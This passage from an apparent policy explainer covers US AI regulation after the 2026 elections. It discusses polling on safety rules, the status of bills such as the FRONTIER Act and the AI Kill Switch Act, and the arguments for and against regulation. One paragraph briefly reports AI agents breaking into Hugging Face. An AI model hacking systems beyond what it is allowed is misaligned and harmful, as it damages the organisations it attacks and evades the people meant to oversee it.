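The safety questions above don't test whether people would still support regulation if it cost them money. The closest evidence is a Politico poll on data centres, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. If a small cost reduced support for mandatory safety standards in the same proportion as the $5 did, that support would fall from 78% to about 48%. This would no longer be a majority, but it would still be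 far more than the 8% who wanted no regulation. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds, because the cost of safety rules is less visible than an electricity bill.

Voters may also support a rule without caring much about it. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Bores's new advocacy group, which had no reason to want that result, commissioned the poll.

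The November elections seem to contradict this only in part. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe that question as covering both AI and data centres. The difference matters because someone who voted against a data centre's noise and higher electricity prices did not necessarily vote for audits of frontier models. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its own exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

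Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states with early contests from 26 October to 3 November. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, citing an Axios report, 88% wanted presidential candidates to promise a comprehensive AI law within their first year in office, and 83% wanted them to refuse AI companies' money. These voters are more partisan than the general public, and "comprehensive" could describe almost any of the bills now in Congress.

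### Where the US bills stand

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They take control in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |
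| H.R. 9363, to establish CAISI in law | Part of the Obernolte and Trahan package | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Introduced in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in July; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |
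| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Announced on 3 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Planned |

Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal also called the SAFE AI Act, so the name alone could refer to either one.

The FRONTIER Act has come closest to a bipartisan text on catastrophic risk, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may now advance the revised version without him because he has not signed on to her changes. The two agree on disclosure, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power, but they still have no agreed text.

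Democrats cannot pass a law alone. In the Senate they would normally need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him, assuming every Democrat voted to override. Sponsors therefore have a reason to keep the support of Republicans like Obernolte even when they have the votes to pass a bill in the House.

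Democrats are also divided over who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. An informal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, may be more useful in the short term. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, lead the group, which has more than two dozen members and plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

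Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, several of them called for regulation. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Murphy wanted a system that lets research continue safely, while Khanna wanted a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

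Republicans are not united behind the president either. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, names Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as the most prominent Republican to distance himself from Trump's stance. Some Democratic strategists now see AI regulation as an issue that wins elections. That could speed up a law or tempt both parties to prolong the argument until 2028.

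### The case against new regulation

Opponents say that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses do what once took a large firm. They argue that premature rules would put those gains at risk, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict a useful technology. They give four reasons to think that burden has not been met.

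Lorica, who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, would by default govern AI applications with the laws that already cover each industry. This approach is attractive because a medical regulator knows what a dangerous medical product looks like, whereas a general AI regulator would have to learn every field at once.

This works well for products, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to no industry and had no customer. Computer crime and negligence laws may apply to such cases, but only after the damage is done, and they give officials no information about what is happening inside a lab. Two bills, one from the Republican Josh Hawley with Murphy and another from Trahan, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which suggests that the sponsors doubt current law covers it. Lorica himself supports requiring labs to watch for unauthorised agent activity and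 report serious incidents with internal models. He also wants outside evaluators to have access to those models. But he objects to broad restrictions on development, such as a ban on self-improvement that nobody can define.

**Rules favour incumbents.** Large companies can afford compliance more easily, and they can send experts to help write the rules. Lorica thinks regulators need the labs' technical input but should not let the labs write the rules. He would prefer independent testing like that of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail.

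Size thresholds spare small firms most of the burden, but a few big companies can still shape the rules for one another. However, people and companies from the industry financed both sides of the Bores campaign, so the incumbents evidently disagree about whether regulation helps them.

One argument is that while politicians discuss speculative harms such as extinction, they neglect people whom AI is already hurting. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. Congress has limited attention, so the argument is reasonable.

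In 2026, however, the crowding out mostly went the other way. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, while no frontier safety bill reached the House floor. The public does not seem to think it has to choose, since the AP-NORC poll found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control. Some measures also serve both purposes, such as incident reports, which can reveal a hospital's AI system that is failing patients today or an early sign of a more serious danger.

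**The race with China matters more.** If American companies slow down, a less careful government may get the most powerful systems first and set the terms for everyone. Trump has given this as his reason for opposing a slowdown, and Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena it is the argument he hears against safety rules.

The objection has little force against disclosure or incident reports, which take few people and little time. MeriTalk reported in October that Schiff sees competition as a reason for common rules. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, so Liccardo wants to let American labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests and ways to verify them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that goes further, with a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Opponents can fairly answer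 that neither government has agreed to anything like this.

### Where agreement is widest and where it breaks

Agreement is widest on outside checks and incident reports. Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and third-party audits already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting. The Trump administration also wants outside auditors, through the voluntary Accord it signed with the companies.

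The administration disagrees with most of the others about whether these checks should be compulsory. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He and Schiff both accept that someone should check the models, so they disagree mainly about what government should do and much less about whether AI is risky.

Distrust of government also explains much of the disagreement over stopping a model. Anthropic warns of catastrophe more forcefully than most companies, yet the bill it drafted after the Commerce Department's intervention in June would require officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Leadership Now would let the government halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

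People disagree about limiting the pace of AI development mainly because of competition with rivals. Amodei and Trump both worry about China, but Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow a short delay, while Trump does not want to give up any of it. The disagreement over banning superintelligence is about the risk itself. Sanders and Amodei both describe the danger as extreme, but Amodei believes developers can learn to control such a system, and Sanders would not let them try.

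People who oppose a limit on AI seldom have only one reason, and some give whichever sounds best. A drafter can find out which reason matters most by asking what would change their minds. Someone who would accept a waiting period if China verifiably adopted one is worried about rivals, and a clause that suspends the limit when a rival breaks its promise might win them over. Someone who would accept an order from a judge but not from a cabinet secretary distrusts officials, and letting a court issue the orders can meet that concern. Someone who would accept neither probably thinks the danger is too small to justify a limit, and only new evidence about AI systems is likely to persuade them.
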